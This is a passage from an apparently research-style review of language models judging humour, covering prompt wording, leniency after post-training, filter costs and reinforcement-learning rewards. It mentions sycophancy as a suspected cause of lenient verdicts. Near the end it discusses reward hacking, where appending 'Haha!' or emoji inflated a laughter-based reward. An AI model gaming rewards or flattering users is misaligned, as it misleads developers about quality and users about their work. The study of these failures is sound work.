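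The rule about general wit makes acceptance even easier. If it works as a seventh criterion with the same error rate, the judge accepts 92 per cent of unfunny captions. But the criteria overlap a lot, and one pun can satisfy three of them. If all six always agreed, the judge would accept only 30 per cent of unfunny captions under any of the rules. A real judge with a 30 per cent error rate on each criterion would probably accept between 30 and 88 per cent.

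The volunteers who labelled the captions also had generous instructions, yet they voted "humorous" at most 56 per cent of the time, so broad wording alone doesn't make a judge accept nearly everything. But unlike the printed prompt, their guidelines gave reasons for answering 0 and told them to rely on their own impression. Those two additions may partly explain the difference between the people and the models.

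Turgeman and colleagues used a similar prompt, telling their models to decide whether a text was funny based on "wit, irony, absurdity, or comedic timing" without saying how many of these a text needed.

### Changing one word

*Crowd Score* (2022) tested how the wording of the labels affects a humour judge. It asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to classify eight jokes as "Funny" or as an opposite, and tried eight different opposites. "Boring" and "dull" worked best. On the full set of 52 jokes, of which 37 counted as funny, balanced accuracy was 0.70 with "boring" and 0.60 with "not funny".

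This gap could easily be due to chance, because only 15 of the jokes were unfunny. The full set also included the eight jokes the researchers had used to choose the word. When they added one example of a funny joke and one of an unfunny joke, the gap shrank, with scores of 0.78 and 0.76.

By a rough estimate from the published scores, GPT-3 called about 60 per cent of the jokes funny when the alternative was "boring" and about 40 per cent when it was "not funny". The base rate was 71 per cent, so GPT-3 chose "funny" too rarely in both cases. The model is obsolete, but the result shows that a plain choice between "funny" and "not funny" doesn't always lead to too many yeses.

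*A good pun is its own reword* has much better evidence on wording. The researchers asked models whether a text was "a pun" and, in a second version of the prompt, whether it was "a non-pun". The two versions were otherwise the same, and both allowed either answer. The non-puns were mostly proverbs and jokes without wordplay. The table gives the results for puns that use two meanings of one word.

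| Model | Non-puns called puns, "pun" wording | Non-puns called puns, "non-pun" wording | Puns recognised, "pun" wording | Puns recognised, "non-pun" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78% | 27% | 99% | 85% |
| Gemini Pro | 83% | 33% | 100% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38% | 27% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 37% | 32% | 99% | 99% |

For GPT-3.5, a one-word change to the prompt reduced the false positive rate by 51 percentage points and raised precision from 62 to 80 per cent. Its sensitivity hardly changed (d′ went from 1.57 to 1.67), but its criterion moved from −1.54 to −0.21, so it needed much more evidence before it called a text a pun. The wording mattered far less for GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models.

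If the assumptions of signal detection theory hold, these shifts suggest roughly how rewording could change the caption results. If new wording moved GPT-4.1's criterion as far as it moved GPT-3.5's, GPT-4.1 would call about 45 per cent of the captions funny, almost exactly the base rate. If its criterion moved only as far as GPT-4 Turbo's, the figure would be about 85 per cent, compared with 88 per cent in the experiment. Even the larger shift would raise its precision only from 0.47 to about 0.55, because GPT-4.1 separated funny captions from unfunny ones so poorly.

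### Do models simply like to say yes?

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. If language models had the same bias, they would tend to answer yes to "Is this caption funny?" whatever the caption.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how the form of a question affects the answers of five models, using questions about legal texts. In the neutral form, a model chose between two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void". In the yes/no form, the question became "Is this clause valid?" In English, all five models moved towards "no" when given the yes/no form. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first option 63 per cent of the time in the neutral form, but answered yes only 37 per cent of the time. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

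When Braun asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", GPT-4o said yes 57 per cent of the time, although its neutral answers implied only 37 per cent. The other four models also said yes far more often than their neutral answers implied. The results for this form of the question don't support Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no", whatever it means. The neutral form may explain the mismatch, because it always listed the option that later became "yes" first, and a model that favours the first option would have chosen it too often. In any case, the study doesn't support the idea that models say yes to everything.

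The captions came with pictures, though, and some models are strongly biased towards answering yes to questions about pictures. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, tested the open-weight model LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of nearly identical questions, where the right answer was yes for one and no for the other. On three of the six tests, it answered yes more than 90 per cent of the time. One of these tests used captions that differed only in word order. *VaPR* (2025) reports a weaker bias towards yes in versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL.

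LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and neither paper shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same tendency. This tendency may have contributed to the caption results, but it can't explain over-prediction on puns, which involve no pictures.

The results on French puns show that a question without any criteria can also produce over-prediction. Ermakova and colleagues asked only "Is the following text a wordplay?", and all four models found wordplay in the automatic translations much more often than the translators did. Llama's results are less certain because 30 per cent of its outputs were just the letter "O", which the researchers took to be the start of "Oui".

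Ermakova and colleagues asked Gemini to explain the pun in "I think my learning curve has turned into a circle", and it did. When they asked why the same sentence was not a pun, it responded that no word had two senses. Both prompts assumed the answer, so the example shows that a leading prompt can change Gemini's response, but not how Gemini would have responded to a neutral question.

### Making a rule stricter on purpose

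*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) varied how strict a prompt was. The judges read records of what an AI agent had done and decided whether its behaviour was safe. The basic prompt had the same structure as the humour prompt. It listed six kinds of unsafe behaviour, and any one of them was enough for a verdict of "unsafe".

The researchers wrote a strict and a lenient version of the safety prompt. The strict version used phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient one used phrases such as "clearly and significantly", and told the judge to lean towards "safe". Because the strict version encourages the judge to answer "unsafe", it corresponds to a humour prompt that encourages the judge to answer "funny".

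Five models each judged 200 records under both the strict and the lenient version. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32 and 70.5 per cent of each model's verdicts. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from "unsafe" to "safe", the intended direction. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect. It changed at most about 10 per cent of verdicts beyond those that changed when a model judged the same prompt again.

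Models clearly respond to how strict a rule is, so a humour prompt that demanded clear amusement and told the model to answer 0 when in doubt would probably produce far fewer yeses. But the new rule also changed many verdicts on records that humans had labelled the same way under strict and lenient standards. For GPT-5.4 mini, it changed 59 per cent of verdicts on these records, compared with 70 per cent on the disputed ones. A stricter humour prompt could likewise make a model reject good jokes along with bad ones.

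Better wording also can't give a model the threshold that a particular group of people uses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judges' and human raters' scores for how engaging replies were in two collections of conversations, using the same wording for both. The judges scored replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels lower than the raters did on one collection, but only 0.01 to 0.31 levels lower on the other. The raters of the first collection had given the top score much more often. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the scoring instructions without using human labels made judges agree more with one another, but not more with people.

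The wording of the question could therefore explain much of the closed models' high positive rates, though the evidence is indirect. It is much less likely to explain why they are poor at telling good captions from bad ones.

### How to measure the share on the captions

Zhang and colleagues checked whether rewording mattered only for the prompts used to generate captions. To test how it affects judgments, researchers could give the same models the same 266 captions with several versions of the question.

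| Version | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The printed prompt | the starting point for comparison |
| The same, with a placeholder as the example output | the effect of the positive example |
| The same, without the rule about general wit | the effect of the catch-all |
| The same, but requiring three resources | the effect of "any one is enough" |
| The volunteers' own guidelines | whether the same instructions produce the same standard |
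| "Is this caption funny?" | the effect of the whole list of theories |
| "Is this caption unfunny?" | whether the model says yes whatever the question |

If a model said yes to nearly every caption, both when asked whether the caption was funny and when asked whether it was unfunny, it would have a habit of saying yes. If it called nearly every caption funny but rarely said yes when asked whether one was unfunny, it would be treating most of them as funny.

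For the other versions, the share of over-prediction due to wording is the fall in the positive rate divided by the original gap between the positive rate and the base rate. GPT-4.1's gap was 43 percentage points. If the volunteers' guidelines cut its positive rate from 88 to 60 per cent, the difference in instructions would account for about 28 of the 43 points, or two thirds.

The researchers would have to run each version several times, since Weng and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same prompt disagreed up to 6.8 per cent of the time. They would also need to count the true and false positives for each version, since a lower positive rate alone wouldn't show that a model's yeses had become more informative.

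## Does training make models lenient judges?

A stricter prompt would probably make a model call fewer captions funny, but the model may also have learned to be lenient during training.

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training typically follows. People or other models compare two replies to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the preferred one more likely.

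Suppose a user writes a joke and asks whether it is funny. One reply praises the joke and the other politely explains why it doesn't work. If raters tend to prefer the praise even when the joke is bad, training on their choices will make the model more likely to praise jokes. The model might then be just as lenient when a developer wants an honest verdict on 266 captions.

Sakabe and colleagues suggest that training contributed to the high scores in their Oogiri study. They think instruction and preference tuning make models cooperative and positive, and therefore hesitant to give negative feedback. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, makes models force ordinary sentences into the form of a pun. Neither team tested its explanation.

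### What the hypothesis predicts

A standard result about preference training makes the idea more precise. In the ideal case,

log-odds of "yes" after training = log-odds before + (r_yes − r_no) / β

where r_yes and r_no measure how much raters like each answer, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. If raters prefer "yes" by the same amount for every joke, training adds the same constant to every joke's log-odds. With a constant of 2, a caption that had a 45 per cent chance of a yes would now have an 86 per cent chance. The order of the jokes would not change, so sensitivity would stay the same and only the criterion would fall. A stricter threshold would then undo the effect.

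However, models do give some kinds of negative verdict. They gave serious Oogiri answers low scores and rejected most of the random sentences in the pun test. Moderation models call harmless comments toxic, and the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* rated replies as less engaging than people did.

A narrower version of the hypothesis is that models avoid telling people that their attempts have failed. This is consistent with the low Oogiri scores, because calling a serious answer unfunny isn't a criticism. It also fits GPT-4o's restraint in predicting laughter in Japanese chats, because a prediction isn't a judgement of anyone's work. But a model that only recognised the form of a joke would behave in much the same way, so it is hard to tell from the humour results whether models are reluctant to criticise or fail to notice that a joke doesn't work.

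### Lenient marking of programming feedback

The closest parallel comes from a task with right answers. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. All 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts had labelled the roughly 6,000 comments from six of the models and found 7.6 per cent invalid. A comment was invalid if it suggested an incorrect change or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

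Most of the judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid comments but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid ones. The table compares a hypothetical judge with rates of exactly 96 and 25 per cent to two judges from the study and to GPT-4.1 on the captions. The last column shows the precision each would have if 45 per cent of the items were good, as in the caption data.

| Judge | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | d′ | c | Precision at 45% good |
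|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback judge at the 96% and 25% limits | 96% | 75% | 1.08 | −1.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, on feedback | 84% | 47% | 1.07 | −0.45 | 0.60 |
| Vote of 14 judges, four rejections needed | 96% | 69% | 1.20 | −1.10 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1, on captions | 92.5% | 84% | 0.43 | −1.22 | 0.47 |

The judge in the first row is about as lenient as GPT-4.1 was with captions, but more than twice as sensitive. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest of the 14, was about as sensitive as the judge in the first row but much less lenient. Post-training evidently doesn't make every model equally lenient.

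Humour may make judging harder, but a model can be very lenient even when differences in taste aren't involved, as when it approves a comment about code that doesn't exist.

The study doesn't show that preference training caused the leniency, because it included no base models. The judges may have missed many of the errors, and accepting a comment when in doubt made sense because more than nine in ten were valid. For a judge with a d′ of 1.08, accuracy on this set is highest with a criterion of about −2.3, which is more lenient than the −1.21 in the table. On the captions, GPT-4.1 would have been most accurate with a slightly strict criterion of about 0.5. A model biased towards judging work as good could therefore do well on the feedback and badly on the captions.

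The prompt may also have contributed. It presented the comments as a teaching assistant's, with a warning that they might be invalid, and its only worked example was a comment labelled "valid". The only example in the humour prompt that Zhang and colleagues printed also has a positive verdict.

### Correcting the leniency with votes and regression

Jain and colleagues estimated what share of each model's comments was valid. The worst estimate from a single judge was 17.6 percentage points from the human figure. A majority vote of all 14 judges still had a maximum error of 14.8 points, partly because almost a tenth of the verdicts were missing or unusable. After the researchers recovered most of those verdicts, the maximum error fell to 4.8 points.

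The researchers got a better result with a "minority veto", which counts a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The maximum error fell to 2.8 points, but they needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

The veto still accepted 69 per cent of the invalid comments, but its percentage estimates were close because its mistakes almost cancelled out. It wrongly accepted about 5 per cent of all the comments and wrongly rejected about 4 per cent. With the same error rates for good and bad items, it would call 81 per cent of a set like the captions funny, when only 45 per cent were.

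Voting helped so little because the judges often made the same mistakes. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. If each judge had independently missed 75 per cent of the invalid comments, only about 2 per cent would have got past all 14.

The researchers' other method was a regression that applied the relation behind the Rogan-Gladen correction to every pair of feedback writer and judge. It used the 196 observed percentages from 14 writers and 14 judges to estimate each writer's true share of valid comments and two accuracy rates for each judge, 42 unknowns in all. It also penalised estimates that differed from the values known from human labels.

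Without any human labels, the regression's maximum error was 15.8 points, because it tended to reproduce the judges' overestimates. With labels for one writer, it matched the best vote. With labels for five writers, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points across the six choices of which writer to leave out. However, that took roughly 5,000 labelled comments, and the method estimates a percentage without showing which comments are bad. It also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate for every writer, which was badly wrong in Fiedler's example of biology answers.

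### Full marks for creativity

Short stories are closer to jokes than programming feedback is, because people judge both partly by taste. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) took 100 human-written stories from a Reddit forum and had five recent models write 100 more. People and one large open-source model rated the stories for creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who or what had written them. The table gives the average scores, out of 5, for four of the qualities.

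| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Model, human stories | Model, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

The model gave every AI-written story a 5 for creativity, so its scores couldn't distinguish good stories from bad ones. Its scores for human-written stories varied more, but their rank correlation with people's scores was only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, which matters a great deal in jokes.

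Tutone and colleagues emphasise that the judge favoured AI-written stories, but most of its leniency applied to human-written ones too. Averaged over all 11 qualities, it scored human stories 1.34 points higher than people did. For AI stories, the gap was only 0.26 points wider, although the true preference may be larger because scores couldn't go above 5.

The researchers used only one judge and did not compare base models with post-trained ones. Their results show that a judge can be extremely lenient about creative writing, but they do not establish that training caused the leniency.

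### Do models favour machine-written text?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own writing more highly than its quality deserves. Researchers also use the term more loosely for a preference for text by other language models, and both studies of creative writing fit this looser sense better. The story judge gave full marks for creativity to work by five models. In the Oogiri study, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each gave Gemini's jokes a slightly higher average score than their own.

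One possible reason is that machine-written text is more familiar to a model. Tutone and colleagues measured how predictable the words in each story were to the judge. The judge tended to give more predictable stories higher scores on all 11 qualities, including novelty and originality, where one might expect the opposite. The correlation doesn't show that predictability raised the scores, since AI stories may be more predictable and also have other features the judge favours.

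GPT-5 wrote all the captions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so a general preference for machine-written text could have led all three closed models to call more of them funny. GPT-4.1 was the strictest of the three even though it comes from the same company as GPT-5, so sharing a developer had no visible effect. Measuring the general preference would require human-written captions labelled by the same annotators.

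A preference for machine-written text also can't fully explain over-prediction. GPT-4 and Gemini called more than half of the Croatian tweets humorous, and people presumably wrote most of those. The preference may have contributed to the leniency in Jain and colleagues' study, where language models wrote all the feedback.

### The same models before and after post-training

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions, though not on jokes. In one task, the models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries were written by a person or an AI. In another, they judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Both versions of each model received the same plain prompt, and Laubrock calculated d′ from the probabilities they gave the two possible answers.

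Laubrock also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. If a probe is right where the model's own answers are wrong, the model contains information that its answers don't reflect.

The probes did well on authorship, with a median d′ between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the type of text, but the models' own answers were often near chance or worse. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.56), though not in every model or with every prompt wording.

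The probes were perfect or nearly perfect on negated statements, but several base models judged these statements badly. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 answered "False" almost every time. Post-training largely or completely corrected their answers. The table shows the results for those two models alongside some of the authorship results.

| Judgement | Model | d′ before post-training | d′ after post-training |
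|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship of textbook summaries | Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Authorship of textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Truth of negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |

A negative d′ means the model tended to rank the items in the wrong order. Post-training made Apertus worse at one judgement but gave it a perfect score on the other, with a d′ of 4.54, the highest the test could measure.

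The developers of three of the model families had published versions from each stage of post-training. In these families, most of the change in authorship judgements occurred during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training usually added little. This is some evidence that preference training doesn't cause everything that changes after pretraining. But these figures measure sensitivity, not the leniency that the hypothesis about humour concerns.

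### Why training helped one judgement and hurt another

Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests in each to judge whether statements were true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Post-training may therefore have improved the models' judgements of truth, while their judgements of authorship depend on what they learned elsewhere.

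To test whether practice could have such an effect, Laubrock trained copies of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and gave some copies an additional 1,994 authorship judgements about news articles. d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries when these judgements were correctly labelled, but stayed close to zero on both when the labels were random.

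The correct labels made the model worse on chat messages, where d′ was −0.58. The features that marked AI writing in news didn't mark it in chats, but the model still relied on them. Turgeman and colleagues' humour models similarly did much worse on kinds of humour they hadn't been trained on.

Laubrock's hotel review task produced the result most like that of the caption experiment. Half the reviews came from real guests and half from people who had never stayed at the hotel. The post-trained models called 83 to 92 per cent of them "Truthful". Their d′ was between 0 and 0.86, although probes reached 2.5 or more. Laubrock reports the share of "Truthful" answers only for the post-trained models, so we can't tell whether training increased it.

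### What this could mean for jokes

Laubrock's findings raise the possibility that a model has some internal measure of how funny a caption is and still calls almost every caption funny. In a pilot on detecting AI-written chat messages, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14 per cent of its own messages AI-written, yet its confidence ratings ranked an AI message above a human one between 69 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt. GPT-4.1 may likewise be able to rank captions better than its verdicts suggest, but testing this with a probe would require access to its weights, and nobody has published its confidence ratings for those captions.

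Training on labelled captions made Qwen's verdicts more precise. It may have taught the model either to use information it already had or something new about what the annotators liked. We can't tell which without probes from before and after training.

There is less reason to expect a clear internal signal for humour than for authorship or truth. Questions of authorship and truth have definite answers, and simple word counts could separate the AI texts from the human ones very well. People barely agree on how funny a joke is, so a probe trained on their labels might find little. The models in Laubrock's main experiments were also small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

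Post-training may also change how strongly a prompt affects a judge. Laubrock told the models that either 20 or 80 per cent of the texts were AI-written and measured how far the log-odds of their answers moved. The base models' log-odds moved by 6 to 51 per cent of the amount expected from probability theory, while those of five of the six post-trained models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. This was partly because the post-trained models gave more extreme probabilities in general.

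Laubrock speculates that post-trained models treat such a sentence as a hint about the expected answer. If so, a humour prompt whose only example is a positive verdict could make a post-trained model more lenient than a base model. The effects of the prompt and training would then be hard to separate, because each would depend on the other.

### A test that would isolate training

The caption experiment can't show how post-training affects leniency. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen before and after training on captions, but the earlier version was presumably already a post-trained chat model. Turgeman and colleagues tested base models on humour, but they reported accuracy without the share of texts the models called funny.

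A better test would ask one model the same plain question about the same written jokes, and about some serious sentences as a control, after each stage of its training. Researchers could then calculate d′ and c for the jokes at each stage. The published versions of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 make this test possible.

If c fell during preference training while d′ stayed about the same, that would support the simplest form of the hypothesis. If c fell during supervised fine-tuning, the example conversations would be a more likely cause. If the base model already called nearly every joke funny, the leniency would have come from pretraining or the prompt. Some base models might not give a usable answer. On the truth questions, the Gemma 3 base models put only 18 to 32 per cent of their probability on "True" and "False" combined.

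A set the size of the caption data (266 jokes), with a base rate of 45 per cent, would give researchers about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 in the criterion of a judge like GPT-4.1. For comparison, the criteria of GPT-4.1 and the trained Qwen model differed by 1.56.

Even a drop at the preference stage wouldn't prove that raters' liking for praise caused it, since that stage changes many other things about a model. Researchers could test this directly by giving two copies of the same fine-tuned model the same preference training, except for the comparisons in which someone asks for an opinion on their work. For those comparisons, one copy would learn from raters who preferred encouragement, and the other from raters who preferred an accurate verdict.

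## What happens when a lenient judge filters or rewards generated jokes?

Developers can use a humour judge to filter which generated jokes people see, or to reward a model so that it learns to write more of the jokes the judge rates highly. A lenient judge is of little use as a filter and may do harm as a source of rewards.

HUMORCHAIN uses its discriminator, the trained Qwen model, as a filter. GPT-5 writes a caption, a safety check looks for insults, and the system delivers the caption if the discriminator accepts it. Otherwise, the system chooses another comic recipe and submits a new caption. A zero-shot judge could also filter captions by answering yes or no.

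### Fewer bad captions, but not cheaper good ones

The table shows what each filter would produce if new captions resembled the 266 in the validation set and each retry were independent. It uses the average price Zhang and colleagues report for writing one caption, $0.0082, and excludes the cost of running the judge.

| Filter | Share of delivered captions that are funny | Captions written per caption delivered | Cost per funny caption delivered | Unfunny captions delivered per 100 funny ones |
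|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 1.00 | $0.018 | 122 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.4% | 1.14 | $0.020 | 111 |
| Trained Qwen (the discriminator) | 67.0% | 2.74 | $0.034 | 49 |

Filtering with GPT-4.1 changes very little. The discriminator removes most of the bad captions, but it also discards 46 per cent of the funny ones. For 100 captions to pass the discriminator, GPT-5 has to write 274. About 124 of those are funny, but only 67 of the 124 pass.

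No filter can make funny captions cheaper. If a caption costs k to write, b is the base rate and T is the judge's true positive rate, a share bT of everything written is both funny and accepted, so

cost per funny caption delivered = k / (bT)

T can't be more than 1, so the cost per funny caption is lowest when the judge rejects nothing funny, which a system with no filter already achieves. The benefit of a filter is fewer bad captions. For each funny caption, the discriminator adds about 1.5 cents to the cost and removes about 0.7 unfunny ones, so avoiding an unfunny caption costs roughly 2 cents. That is a good deal if a bad joke might drive a customer away, but a poor one if somebody will read through the captions and pick one anyway.

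The real costs could differ somewhat. A retry starts from the choice of recipe, so it may not need a new description of the picture and could cost less than $0.0082. Using GPT-4.1 would also mean paying for it to process every picture and a long prompt, which could easily outweigh its small benefit.

A developer who mainly wants cheap funny captions should consider how the captions are generated before considering a filter. A plain zero-shot caption from GPT-5 cost $0.0007, and people rated 41 per cent of such captions humorous in a separate test. That is under a fifth of a cent per funny caption, about a tenth of the cost of HUMORCHAIN without a filter, though the percentages of funny captions for the two methods come from different rating procedures.

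### When the retries run out

If the discriminator rejects the first caption and all five retries, HUMORCHAIN delivers the highest-rated of the six. The discriminator accepts 36.5 per cent of captions, so if every attempt had the same chance, all six would fail for about 6.6 per cent of pictures. HUMORCHAIN would write an average of 2.56 captions per picture, slightly below the published 2.74, which is the average with no limit on retries.

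The fallback also lowers the quality of the output. People had labelled 55 of the discriminator's 169 rejected captions funny (33 per cent). If fallback captions were funny at the same rate, 65 per cent of delivered captions would be funny instead of 67 per cent. The highest-rated rejected caption is probably better than the average one, but the system may need the fallback more often than this calculation suggests, because failures probably cluster. Some pictures contain nothing odd to joke about, so all six attempts could be weak.

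If GPT-4.1 were the filter, it would reject six captions in a row about three times in a million, so the limit would hardly ever matter.

The paper lists 67.0 per cent as the "Proportion of Humorous Outputs" after adding the discriminator, but this figure is the discriminator's precision on the validation set (65 out of 97). It doesn't come from new labels on the finished loop's captions. In a separate evaluation, people rated 81 per cent of the complete system's captions humorous, but the paper gives no matching rating for the system without the discriminator.

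### Did people prefer the filtered captions?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the systems by showing people two captions for the same picture and asking which was funnier. The table gives the share of comparisons that HUMORCHAIN won with and without its discriminator.

| Opponent | With discriminator | Without discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 69.5% | 85.0% |
| Prompt with examples, humour theory and step-by-step reasoning | 68.0% | 83.0% |
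| CLoT | 68.3% | 62.6% |
| Captions from the OxfordTVG-HIC dataset | 86.0% | 78.8% |

The version of HUMORCHAIN with the discriminator won 74.5 per cent of 300 comparisons against the version without it, and lost the rest. This is about what we would expect from the precision figures. Suppose people always prefer a funny caption to an unfunny one and have no preference otherwise. A system that is funny 67 per cent of the time should then win 61 per cent of comparisons against one that is funny 45 per cent of the time if ties count as half a win, or 71 per cent if ties don't count. By the same reasoning, a version filtered by GPT-4.1 would win only 51 or 52 per cent.

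The first two rows of the table are very hard to reconcile with that result. If the discriminator improves the captions, the filtered version should beat the zero-shot prompt more often than the unfiltered version does, but its win rate was 15.5 points lower. With 300 comparisons on each side, that gap is far too large to be chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn such wins into ratings, a system that beats the unfiltered version 74.5 per cent of the time should beat the zero-shot prompt about 94 per cent of the time.

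The comparisons may have come from different occasions. The paper's text describes nine methods and ten comparisons, but its tables contain ten methods and fifteen comparisons, and the five extra comparisons are the ones that involve the unfiltered version. If Zhang and colleagues added those later, they may have used different volunteers or pictures. The 85 per cent may also be too high. When they reworded the unfiltered version's prompts, the new version was about as good as the original, winning 47.5 per cent of comparisons against it, but it beat the zero-shot prompt only 72.5 per cent of the time.

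The head-to-head comparison is the best evidence that the discriminator helps, because the two systems differ only in the discriminator and its retries. But the results are too inconsistent to rely on the exact size of the benefit.

### Choosing the best of several

A developer can generate several captions and keep the best instead of retrying until one passes. If captions succeed or fail independently, 95 per cent of batches of five contain at least one that people would find funny, so a good judge will usually have one to choose.

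GPT-4.1 accepts 88 per cent of captions, so it would accept all five in about 53 per cent of batches and at least two in more than 99.9 per cent. The developer would then have to choose at random among the accepted captions, and the chosen one would be funny 47 per cent of the time.

Picking the highest-scoring caption could work better. If the assumptions of signal detection theory hold and GPT-4.1 is as sensitive near the top of the scale as its few rejections imply, the caption it scores highest out of five would be funny about 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent for the discriminator's. The estimate for GPT-4.1 may well be too high, since its scores for Oogiri answers hardly distinguished popular jokes from unpopular ones.

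In *From Perception to Punchline*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) report scores that failed to distinguish good jokes from bad ones. They built HUMOR, a meme-writing system separate from HUMORCHAIN, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to score memes from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Gemini gave memes made by people nearly the same scores as the same images with the text removed, which left no written joke to judge. It distinguished the two clearly when it ranked six versions of a meme side by side. Its rankings also agreed fairly well with those of nine people on five sets of memes, with an average rank correlation of 0.72, though the textless images probably raised that figure because they are easy to rank last.

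Judges can also be unreliable when comparing jokes. While choosing a judge for their HumorRank leaderboard, Ajayi and Mitra found that models gave jokes similar scores when rating them singly, but favoured jokes from their own model family when comparing them. Their later project, *HumorGen* (2026), used Llama 3.3 to rank 24 candidate jokes for each of 1,200 prompts. In a check on 60 pairs of good jokes, Llama agreed with the consensus of three people on 35 (58.3 per cent). The paper describes this as well above chance, but it isn't clearly better than guessing.

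### What a constant reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model writes something, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. A popular method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Each answer gets an "advantage",

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

where r is its reward, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

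If every joke in the group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. With eight captions per group and GPT-4.1's yes or no as the reward, this would happen in about 36 per cent of groups, compared with about 74 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When GPT-4.1 rejects one caption out of eight, the rejected caption gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each, so the writer mostly learns what to avoid. This has some value because GPT-4.1's rejections were right more often than random ones would have been. But a writer that produced only captions like those GPT-4.1 already accepts would be funny 47 per cent of the time, up from 45, and further training with this judge would not improve it.

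Scores that are almost constant cause a different problem, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a judge gives seven jokes 90 out of 100 and the eighth 91. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would get if the others had scored 10. If the one-point difference was random, the model learns from noise as if it were a strong preference.

Li and colleagues checked for this kind of weakness before choosing a judge for part of HUMOR's reward. They had models write captions and the reasoning behind them at five intended levels of quality, then asked two open-weight models to score the results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave its own output an average of 0.69 at the lowest level and 0.63 at the highest, so it would have rewarded the worst work slightly more than the best. The researchers chose Keye-VL-8B, whose scores for its own output rose from 0.28 at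 the lowest level to 0.69 at the highest, although they peaked one level below the top.

### Jokes written to please the judge

A reward can also vary a lot and still be wrong. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, which may be text that was rare in the data used to test the judge. If the judge responds to the form of a joke, the easiest way to raise the reward is to write text with a set-up, a twist and a punchline, whether or not it is funny. Researchers call this reward hacking. The 47 per cent precision was measured on captions from GPT-5, which had not been trained to score well with GPT-4.1. Precision could be lower after such training.

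Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, looked for such weaknesses in two automated rewards for conversational humour. One reward used a language model as an audience and measured the probability that its next reply would begin with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a message multiplied that probability by a geometric mean of nearly 600 across 500 conversations, while adding "Okay." had almost no effect. Larson then deleted laughter from both speakers' messages before scoring them. This fixed most of the problem, but "xD" and three emoji still raised the score because they weren't on the list of laughter to delete.

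The other reward was meant to detect replies that were surprising but still made sense. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled into nonsense. Adding a check for fluent language caught the nonsense, but the combined test also rejected some witty replies. Larson used neither version for training.

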